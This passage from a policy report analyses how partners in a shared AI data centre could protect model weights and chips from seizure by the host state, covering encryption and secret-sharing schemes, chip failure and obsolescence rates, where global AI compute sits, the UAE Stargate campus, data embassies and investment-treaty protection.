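If the members encrypted the weights, they would not have to trust the host with any secret. But they would have to decrypt the answers outside the host's reach, and the key that decrypts the answers would normally decrypt the weights too. Four members would therefore have to cooperate to decrypt each answer.

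*Secure multi-party computation* applies secret sharing to the calculation itself. Each of several servers holds a share of the weights that is meaningless on its own, and the servers exchange messages to compute the answer together. *SecureRouter* (2026) notes that this can protect both the weights and users' questions.

The security depends on who runs the servers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two servers and assumes that their operators do not work together, and that a dishonest operator would still follow the procedure and only try to learn from what it saw. A host that has sent in soldiers might not follow the procedure, so the members would need stronger, slower versions of it. They would also have to put the servers in different countries, since a host with both could combine the shares.

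The method is also slow. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, cites an older system called PUMA that took about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take about 11 hours. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of 50 to 200 times on small models, not counting network traffic.

The published slowdowns can be turned into a rough number of chips. The table shows how many unprotected chips would do the same work as the 100,000 chips in the shared data centre:

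| Method | Published cost | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, answering queries | 1–3% slower | 97,000–99,000 |
| Confidential computing, training | 10–13% slower | 87,000–90,000 |
| Multi-party computation | 50–200 times slower, before network traffic | 500–2,000 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 10,000–100,000 times slower, according to *LLM-Redactor* | 1–10 |

The figures come from different models and machines, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. They show why confidential computing is the only one of these methods the members could use for a leading model today, although it depends more than the others on hardware the host holds.

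### Keyholders within the host's reach

All these schemes assume that the keyholders act freely. A share works the same whether a keyholder gives it willingly or a soldier forces them to give it.

The host would have all five shares on the day of the seizure if each member stationed an officer with its share at the data centre, but only its own share if the officers worked in their own capitals. Moving the shares abroad is not enough if the officers can still use them from a laptop at the site.

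People outside the country can also be vulnerable, because they may travel to the host state or have relatives or property there. Companies face the same pressure. For example, a Moscow court ordered some aircraft lessors with assets in Russia to drop an English lawsuit. A member could reduce the risk by giving its share to an institution in which several officials must agree to use it, and by keeping their names secret.

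A keyholder under threat could hand over a false share. If holder 2 in the small example said 4 instead of 2, holders 1 and 2 would get a secret of 5 instead of 7. The weights would stay unreadable, but the captors would learn that the key was wrong as soon as they tried it. They would not know which share was false, so they might threaten every keyholder they held.

Engineers matter as much as keyholders because those who maintain the protected software know where it is weak, and a host could force them to help. The members could bring their foreign staff home, but engineers who are the host's own citizens would remain.

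### A stolen model and a kept aircraft

When Russia kept the leased aircraft, the owners lost the use of them but could still seize any that landed abroad. If a host steals a model, the members can still use their own copies, but they can never be sure of recovering every stolen copy because the host can keep duplicates anywhere. The members therefore permanently lose their say over who runs the model.

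An aircraft loses value as it wears out, while a copy of the weights loses value only as newer models overtake it. If, to pick an arbitrary rate, the weights' value to the host halved every six months, a protection that held for a year would leave the host with a quarter of the original value. Some uses would lose value more slowly. A model good enough to find weaknesses in a power grid's software stays dangerous as long as the grid keeps using that software.

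The host could also keep training the copy on the seized chips, starting where the members left off. Being able to do so may be worth more to the host than the model itself.

### Waiting for the key

A host that plans ahead can wait until four members have released the key for normal use and then send in soldiers, without needing to break the key or threaten anyone. A model that serves users day and night is decrypted almost all the time, so the host could choose nearly any date.

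Encryption therefore protects the models the members are not using, such as backups, retired versions, or a new model they have not yet agreed to run. A host that seized the site before the members voted on a more capable model would get only the older model, as long as the members had trained the new one elsewhere.

If the host seizes the servers while the model is running, it can try to extract the weights, or it can leave the machines on and submit its own questions. Confidential computing does not prevent the host from using the model this way unless the protected software accepts only questions that carry a member's digital signature.

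The members do have one advantage. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys protecting the memory are temporary, and that the hardware destroys them when someone resets the chip or shuts down the protected software. Restarting the model would then take four shares again. The members could use this in several ways:

| Measure | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure when the power fails | The keys disappear, and the weights in memory with them | The host will take care to keep the power on |
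| Emergency button for staff | Someone at the site erases the keys as the soldiers arrive | Soldiers may surprise or threaten the staff, and some staff may side with the host |
| Erasure by remote command | The other members erase the keys from abroad | The host can cut the cables first |
| Erasure when renewals stop | The software erases the weights unless four members renew permission every few hours, much as with a chip licence | The host has until the next renewal, and network faults also stop the model |
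| Erasure on tampering | Sensors destroy the keys if someone opens the machine | The sensors have to work against a state with time and spare machines to practise on |

Erasing the weights when renewals stop works best against cut cables, and a false alarm does little harm because the members can reload the weights from an encrypted backup. Suppose the software waits one hour for a renewal, four network faults a year last longer than this, and collecting four signatures and restarting takes six hours each time. The model would be unavailable for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. The members could therefore set a much shorter limit for the model than for the chips, where a false alarm would halt all work at the site.

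But erasure removes only the copy inside the machine, so it does not help if the host has already taken the weights. A host that controls the building could try to do this quietly, months before any open seizure. Its partners would have no reason to stop renewing, and they might find out only when the model turned up elsewhere. They would therefore be wise to load at the site only models they could accept the host having.

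## How long would seized AI chips stay useful?

A host that broke the licence locks, or seized chips that had none, could run the chips until they wore out. They would become less useful in two ways. Through *wear*, some chips would fail each year, reducing how much computing the host could do. Through *obsolescence*, the host would fall behind others who built larger data centres with better chips, even if its own computing capacity stayed the same.

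### How often AI chips fail

Operators rarely publish how many chips they throw away. They more often report how many times a fault interrupted their work, and many chips survive such faults. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, cites two measurements. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures at ByteDance, while restarting fixed 73% in a study of 256 chips.

Meta has published some of the most detailed recent figures on failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, as is common, that is about one interruption a year for every ten chips. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 32% of the interruptions. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost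 3.3% of its chips in a year. Another 18% of interruptions came from devices attached to the server's internal connections, some of which were AI chips. Counting all of these too raises the loss to 5.2%.

Other sources give higher figures:

- Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports a 9% yearly failure rate from Meta's work on its Llama models. This probably counts interruptions that involved a chip or its memory, so it may overstate how many chips were lost.
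- Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that had 17 failures in 55 days. The chips' own driver identified ten of these, and the usual remedy for each was a restart, a reset or a reboot.
- *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM for hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. The percentage may refer to whole servers.

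| Source | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from faults in chips or nearby devices | 3.3–5.2% |
| Gulf News, on Meta's Llama work | Probably interruptions from chip faults | 9% |
| Lablup | All failures, per chip | 22% |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | All hardware failures | 22–46% |

Losing 5% of chips a year is a reasonable central estimate for a well-run site, because the higher figures probably include many faults that did not destroy a chip. A seized site might do worse, especially if its cooling suffered. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* discusses Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Fans blew cold air in from the bottom of its cabinets, and chips at the bottom survived better than those at the top. More than 95% of the chips in the bottom section lasted three years.

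### What the site needs from outside

A host can keep some of the seized chips idle as spares. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, estimated that large systems need 5–20% spare capacity to cover chip failures. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, a 2018 design, for a year. They tested the chips first, removed the weak ones and installed 10% more than they needed. If 5% of chips failed each year, the host of the five-country data centre could replace them for about two years by setting aside 10,000 of its 100,000 chips.

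Other equipment can stop the whole site even when the chips work. Cui and colleagues studied Delta, a system with 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois. Between January 2022 and May 2024 it had eight system-wide outages, none caused by faulty AI chips. Network problems caused three, file system problems two and maintenance two, and the eighth happened when a tornado disrupted the power supply.

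The host would need a supply of cables, network cards and switches to replace those that fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. If the shared data centre had one such link per chip, about 57 links would fail each month.

Firmware can also fail. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of storage-drive failures at Meta to a firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data. A host would normally need the drive's maker to fix such a bug, or would have to find drives from another supplier.

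Expertise may be the hardest thing to replace. At the Korean cluster, five organisations, including Nvidia's local branch and the storage supplier, worked together to find a storage bottleneck. It appeared when about 60 servers ran together but had not shown up in tests on two to four. At Meta, faulty numbers in the calculations caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and some investigations took several days.

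Newer chips may need more of this help. *Leto* cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100, perhaps because the H100 has more memory. Lablup describes software that did not yet work properly with the new B200. Russia's newest Airbus jets had a similar weakness. But a host that runs the same software on the same machines every day avoids many of the problems of new chips.

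Hardware failures disrupt training the most. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a job on 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes, and an ordinary restart takes up to ten minutes, so useful work fills only 44% of the time. Meta's method raised this to 80%, but a host's engineers might not be able to copy it quickly. Running a finished model is easier because separate groups of servers can each run a copy, and when one server fails, the other copies keep working.

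### Falling behind the leader

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. This growth came about equally from more chips and better chips, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year.

A simple formula combines this growth with wear:

**R(t) = ((1 − f) / g)^t**

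- **R(t)** is the strength of the seized cluster after *t* years, as a share of the leading cluster's.
- **f** is the share of chips that fail each year.
- **g** is the yearly growth in the leading cluster's computing power.

Suppose the host seizes the world's leading cluster, loses 5% of its chips a year and gets no new ones. After one year it has 95% of the cluster's original computing power, while the leader by then has 250% of that original amount. The host therefore has 0.95 / 2.5, or 38%, of the leader's computing power. After two years at the same rates, it has 38% of 38%, or about 14%.

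| Yearly failures (f) | Leader's growth (g) | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 79% | 40% | 16% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 79% | 38% | 14% |
| 9% | 2.5 | 78% | 36% | 13% |
| 46% | 2.5 | 68% | 22% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 88% | 59% | 35% |
| 5% | 3.3 | 73% | 29% | 8% |

The failure rate f has little effect on the decline unless it is very high. At 5%, almost all of the decline comes from the leader's growth, so better maintenance would help the host only a little in a race to train the next model.

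The growth rate matters more, and it may change. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. But Pilz and colleagues forecast that if the earlier trend continued, the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint. If limited power slowed growth to 1.6 times a year, the seized cluster would keep more than half its relative strength after a year.

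The formula also assumes that the host starts with the leading cluster. By June 2025, the leading cluster had the computing power of 300,000 H100 chips. If the shared data centre had opened then with 100,000 H100s, it would have started with a third of that computing power, and all the values in the table would be a third as large.

### Old chips that still do useful work

The formula does not measure what the host can do with the chips in absolute terms. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, 81% would still work after four years, about the share of their planes that Russian airlines had in service four years after losing support.

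The closest evidence on how long AI chips last without their maker's help comes from China. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair them there. About a dozen Chinese companies repair them anyway, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One says it repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers. Industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

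If 5% of the shared data centre's 100,000 chips failed each year, about 420 would need repair each month. One repair company claims it can handle that many, though it could not fix every chip.

Nvidia called using restricted chips without its support a technical and economic "nonstarter". It has a commercial reason to say so, and the repairers have a reason to exaggerate their skill. The demand for repairs suggests that many customers disagree with Nvidia. But the repairers work in or near Shenzhen, where parts and experienced technicians are easy to find. A host without an electronics industry would struggle to build the same service. Repairers also cannot make new chips, whereas Nexperia's Chinese unit could eventually buy replacement wafers from local factories.

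Customers elsewhere also keep old chips in use. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched them. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains that older data centers were designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's newer racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Their owners cannot install the new racks without rebuilding the power and cooling systems, so they keep the A100s running.

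Old chips can even train leading models for some time. Epoch AI found that recent chip designs were used to train the ten largest models of the day for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. They can stay in use this long despite the steep fall in the table because AI companies can keep buying chips of the same design and connect more of them. A host cut off from suppliers has only the chips it seized.

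### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call *depreciation*. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of overestimating how long their chips would stay useful. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

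*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, supports his doubts. It argues that there are too few buyers of used chips to absorb the supply, and that Nvidia releases new designs too quickly for prices to recover. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so an operator with limited power may earn more by replacing a working chip than by keeping it.

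So far, rental prices have not followed this prediction. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that since January 2026 the price of renting an H100 had risen 35%, and the price of renting its successor, the H200, had risen 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. The firm invests in technology companies, so it may not be impartial, but CoreWeave also says that prices for older chips are at or above their earlier levels.

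The prices mainly reflect a shortage of computing power, so they could fall if supply caught up. Statements from Nvidia are a poor guide too. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were "not many" situations in which the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, were fine. In October 2026 he said Nvidia's chips could last eight years or more because the company keeps improving their software, according to *Nvidia* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. A seizer might not receive those updates.

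A chip's market price matters less to a host than what the chip can do. Cao and colleagues found that the price of a V100 had fallen from $10,000 at launch to $60 by March 2026. Their system of 128 second-hand V100s, which would cost about $22,000 to build today, still ran a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. The old chips used far more electricity, and their carbon emissions per token could be over 40 times those of current hardware. That would discourage a company, but a government that controls the power supply may accept it.

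### How much a few months are worth

Obsolescence takes time, so it protects the partners only if the host needs a long time to get what it wants. The *decisive period* is how long the host must have sole use of the system to gain an advantage that its former partners cannot reverse. A host that seized the leading cluster still has 79% of the leader's strength at the end of a three-month decisive period, but 14% at the end of a two-year one.

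Obsolescence also makes the early months more valuable than the later ones. If the host's gain at any moment depends on its strength relative to the leader, with f at 5% and g at 2.5, then 62% of the total value over five years comes in the first year and 22% in the first three months. If the value were spread evenly, the first year would account for 20% and the first three months for 5%.

If obsolescence concentrates the chips' value at the start, the first month's use of the partners' share would be worth about $230 million to the host, up from the earlier estimate of about $50 million. That is still far less than the host's expected loss of $4.1 billion, so only the chance of a decisive lead would make the seizure worthwhile.

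Some hosts may not care about keeping up with the leader. A government that wants to run an existing model for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks needs only enough chips for that job. It could do so for years while the leader moved far ahead, though better defences might eventually make the model less useful.

The argument for a short decisive period relies on AI doing research. Suppose one copy of a model needs eight chips and can do the work of one human researcher. The shared data centre could run 12,500 copies at once. Working day and night for three months, they would do about as much as 13,000 researchers do in a year. If they found ways to make AI software more efficient, the host could run better models on the same chips. The formula counts only hardware, so it would then understate the host's strength. Forethought describes a more extreme, speculative scenario in which the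 leading project disarms its rivals.

The period may well be longer, because the copies might need human supervision and testing new ideas takes chips that could otherwise run more copies. The partners may also have the same model. If a rival ran it on three times as many chips, the rival could do three times as much research, and the host would probably fall behind. The host therefore needs a model much better than anyone else's, or partners who cannot quickly find enough chips to run their own copies.

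Turning a lead in software into industrial or military strength also takes time, because factories and weapons have to be built. Electricity supply can be slow to expand too. In August 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation, even though customers were waiting. Better AI might speed up construction, but it could not remove every delay in obtaining land, materials and electrical equipment.

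Forecasts of computing power do not settle how long seized chips would stay useful, because faster growth elsewhere would leave the host behind sooner but could also bring forward the models that make a short decisive period possible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. If that growth continued and the contest depended on running many agents, a seized cluster that lost 5% of its chips a year would have about 88% of its original share of agent capacity after one month and 21% after a year.

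The disagreement is mostly about whether a model can improve AI quickly without many more chips and human researchers. If it can, a seizure could succeed before obsolescence matters much. If it cannot, the host has to train new models on a shrinking share of the world's computing power, and most of the advantage will probably go to whoever can still buy chips. Neither the partners nor the host can test this in advance, so a host that wrongly expects three months to be enough may still seize the site.

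## Where is AI computing located, and who could take it?

How much a host country could gain from seizing AI chips depends partly on how many are on its territory. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so almost any other host would start with far fewer.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The estimates are based on customs records and figures on domestic chip production.

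The American share of new compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

Customs records don't reliably measure smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

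The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Counting chips would be more useful, because a count of data centres gives the same weight to a small server hall and a huge AI site. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so sites on Epoch's list of the largest hold only about 27% of the world's AI compute. Three of the top 60 are in China.

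ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India's share of world compute at 1.6%. If India seized every AI chip on its soil, it would have about one forty-fifth as much compute as the United States. It could run existing models but would be unlikely to win a race that depended on hardware.

### Who runs the chips

A chip may be in one country and controlled by a company based in another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they build data centres in many countries.

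Richardson and colleagues studied who runs data centres outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects, some only planned, worth about $360 billion. Few projects have published chip counts, so the researchers weighted each project by the money invested in it.

| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
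| Chinese, including those in China | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

The paper attributes about 53% of the investment to foreign operators, including Chinese companies operating inside China. Without those companies, the share is about 49%. The researchers think their data, which end in the third quarter of 2024, undercount Chinese operators.

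The researchers also estimated how much of the world's computing capacity American law could reach. They started with an estimate that 54% is in the United States and added 48% of the rest, for a total of 76%. Epoch's newer figures allow a similar estimate for AI chips. If American companies run 56% of the compute outside the United States and China, and none in China, American law could reach 72% plus about 10%, or 82%. This estimate is rough because it combines chips delivered by 2026 with projects announced by 2024.

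The users may be in yet another country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting chips in data centres abroad.

### Three governments, one building

Up to three governments can put pressure on the same data centre:

| Government | What it can do | What it cannot do |
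|---|---|---|
| Host state | Enter the building, cut the power, stop chips and staff from leaving | Make foreign suppliers send chips, updates or specialists |
| Home state of the operator | Order the company to cut off customers, hand over data or withdraw its staff | Enter the building, or keep the host out |
| State that supplies the chips | Refuse licences for new chips and spare parts | Recover chips already delivered, or disable them unless they have a lock |

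For many data centres abroad, the United States is both the home state and the chip supplier. American companies had some role in 93% of the AI investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded, and every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, also has some power over supply.

The American rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access relies on this power over supply. As ChinaTalk explains, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies computing equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or they face restrictions on future chips. That threat works on a company that wants to expand, but a host that has just seized a site probably expects to lose future deliveries anyway.

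### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced the UAE–US AI Campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, which would make it the largest AI site outside the United States. Its first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was still under construction in late 2026. The UAE's AI minister put Stargate UAE's cost at more than $30 billion, about 50% above the first estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

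The first 200 megawatts of the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi were almost finished by October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. Officials had earlier put the first phase at 500 megawatts (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026), perhaps because they counted other buildings on the campus. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* cites an estimate that 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 Nvidia chips, as many as the five-country data centre has.

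| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Building the site | G42, an Emirati AI company |
| Running Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Owning the chips | Under a preliminary 2025 deal, G42 would get 20% of up to 500,000 chips a year and American companies the rest |
| Permitting exports | The US Commerce Department |

G42's controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Because a company he controls is building the site, the UAE may not need soldiers to take custody of it.

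The United States was slow to permit chip exports to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, subject to security and reporting requirements. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, reports that only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

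That month the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most favourable export treatment. Just Security says this gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology, without the earlier security conditions. Lawyers read the rule more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) says the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but does not abolish it. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says several American companies may receive advanced chips without a licence, while others in the UAE must ask for approval. The lawyers' reading is probably more reliable because they work from the rule's conditions.

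Under one of those conditions, certain approved companies lose their eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027". Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, owned mostly by American investors.

If G42 does so, the United States will become its home state and be able to give it orders, but the UAE will still control the ground, the power supply and the border. Similarly, the Dutch court's order at Nexperia changed who held the votes but not who held the plant in Dongguan.

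Saudi Arabia has built less AI computing capacity than it has announced. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three planned Saudi projects of 1.5, 1 and 1 gigawatts. Humain has spoken of buying 600,000 chips over three years, and it received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. Its executives gave few specifics when they discussed the plans on a Saudi podcast in May 2026. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia.

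### Who could put pressure on whom?

*If Compute is the New Oil*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published shortly before the Iran war, predicts that the United States and the Gulf states will depend on each other. American companies want the Gulf's cheap energy and capital, and the Gulf states need American technology. Just Security argues that the United States gave away much of its leverage with the July rule and got little in return.

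Washington can still stop approving new chip exports. The Gulf states could then turn to China, which CSIS considers a viable alternative because it does not tightly control its chip exports, although its technology is less advanced. For now, the threat of turning to China is weak. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, so little of that is likely to be left for the Gulf. Chinese models are easier to obtain, since many are free to download.

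Gulf states could also hold back money. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. MGX, an Emirati investment company, was among the first backers of the Stargate project in the United States. Withholding payments would hurt American builders, but it would also put at risk the money the Emiratis have already invested there.

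Seizing the chips would be the most drastic step. If the UAE took all 100,000 chips in the first phase, it would gain about ten weeks' supply at the 500,000 a year expected under the preliminary deal. It would probably lose the remaining deliveries, the American engineers and access to OpenAI's newest models. Washington could freeze Emirati investments, as the EU froze Russia's reserves. The UAE also relies on American forces stationed on its soil for protection.

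The campus would be more valuable to seize once it was complete. At the same power per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 2.5 million chips, equal to five years of deliveries, though the oldest would by then be far behind the newest. The UAE would also have less to lose from a seizure if Washington had already stopped the deliveries. Similarly, sanctions had already ended Russia's access to new aircraft when it kept the leased ones.

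### The strikes of 2026

In March 2026 Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

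An enemy attack is a different risk from seizure by the host, and the host is also a victim of it. Iran did not want to run Amazon's servers, so it did not need staff, software or a readable model to attack them. Licence locks and encryption do not protect servers from missiles.

Companies and governments reacted in several ways:

- **Construction continued.** An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped".
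- **The UAE reconsidered the design.** Six people told Reuters that the authorities were revising the plan. Four of them said that the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of sites across the country, perhaps with some underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.
- **Emirati money went abroad.** MGX put more into a data centre in Paris.
- **New deals followed.** On 2 November OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). It concerns the use of AI in the oil business, so it shows that OpenAI wants Gulf customers, but not that investors think Gulf buildings are safe.

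The war also weakened the commercial case for building in the Gulf. Two of the writers at Just Security had modelled the costs. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. When they assumed a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, returns in the UAE fell below those in the United States. For a $30 billion site, that insurance would cost $150 million a year, and insurers can cancel such cover at short notice, as the aircraft lessors found.

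Spreading the campus over several sites in the host country would make it harder to destroy, but the host could still seize it because it would have custody of every site. Only sites in different countries could help protect against that.

An enemy could also cut internet cables. In 2024, damage to four cables under the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. If chips needed regular licences from abroad, someone who cut a site's connections could shut it down without attacking the building.

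### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country agrees that foreign law will apply. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, much as with an ordinary embassy. The site holds backup copies of Estonian state records so the government can keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack.

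Gulf states want to offer the same arrangement for AI. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data centres there under their own law, and let companies serve customers under the law of a foreign state. CSIS lists these proposals among the region's attractions, because foreign governments and firms could avoid much of the local regulation.

If the five-country data centre were a data embassy, with the treaty organisation's law in force inside, the host's police would have no right to enter and its courts could not freeze the equipment. But the custody argument would still apply. The treaty would forbid the host's soldiers to enter but would give no one the means to keep them out, and the host would still control the roads, power and water outside the fence.

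States respect ordinary embassies, usually because they have embassies of their own abroad, but the law could not restore that restraint when it failed in Tehran in 1979. Iranian students took the American embassy without their government's prior approval, and Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, endorsed the takeover afterwards. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages. Iran ignored the order and freed them after 444 days of captivity, as part of a deal in which the United States released billions of dollars of frozen Iranian assets.

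Reciprocity would be weaker for data embassies, because a few countries would host most of them. If the UAE seized Estonian or Japanese data embassies, for example, Estonia and Japan would have few Emirati data centres to seize in return, though they might be able to retaliate against the UAE's other investments abroad.

Estonia's data embassy is also an easier case than a shared AI project, because Estonia would still have the original records at home if Luxembourg seized the servers. If the host of a shared AI project seized the chips, the members would lose the use of them, and the host might obtain a readable model.

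A data embassy would be more useful against a gradual takeover. A Russian decree put foreign companies under temporary managers, and a Chinese court froze Nexperia's shares, both under local law. Such orders would have no legal force inside a data embassy, so staff could lawfully refuse them. To enforce them anyway, the host would have to break a treaty openly, and its dispute would be with another government rather than a company.

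If American law applied inside a data embassy in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would give up most of its legal claims over the site, and the United States would have even more power over it. Smaller partners that feared being excluded would have to ask what protects them from the home state.

### What investment treaties offer

If a host country seizes a data centre, the owner may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. Buildings, servers and shares in a local company would normally count as investments. But tribunals often ask whether the investor committed money or other resources in the host country, for some time and at some risk, and a customer who only rented computing time over the internet might fail that test. Model weights might qualify as intellectual property, but no tribunal appears to have ruled on a seizure of weights or AI chips.

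The owner must also be a national of a country that has an investment treaty with the host state. The United States has one with Bahrain but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. An American company could invest through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty, such as Britain for the UAE, much as Conoco used Dutch subsidiaries in Venezuela. It would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Australia because the company had restructured to gain treaty protection after that point.

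As an Emirati company, G42 generally could not bring a treaty claim against its own government. Becoming an American company would not help, because the United States has no treaty with the UAE that would allow such a claim.

A state can join the ICSID convention, the main arbitration system, without agreeing to arbitrate every claim. When Saudi Arabia joined, it gave notice that it would not submit disputes about oil or "acts of sovereignty". Such a notice does not cancel consent that the state gives in a treaty. But a government would probably describe a seizure as an act of sovereignty, so an investor relying on a contract should check that the contract itself contains clear consent to arbitration.

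Investment treaties offer companies little protection against an enemy's missiles. Many promise investors "full protection and security", which obliges the host country to take reasonable care but not to compensate every loss. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 to a Hong Kong company whose shrimp farm was destroyed during an operation by Sri Lankan forces against rebels. The tribunal found that Sri Lanka had not taken reasonable precautions to avoid the damage. To win compensation, Amazon would have to show a similar failure by Bahrain, which would be hard if Bahrain had tried to shoot the missiles down.

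## What stops a government from seizing AI systems at home?

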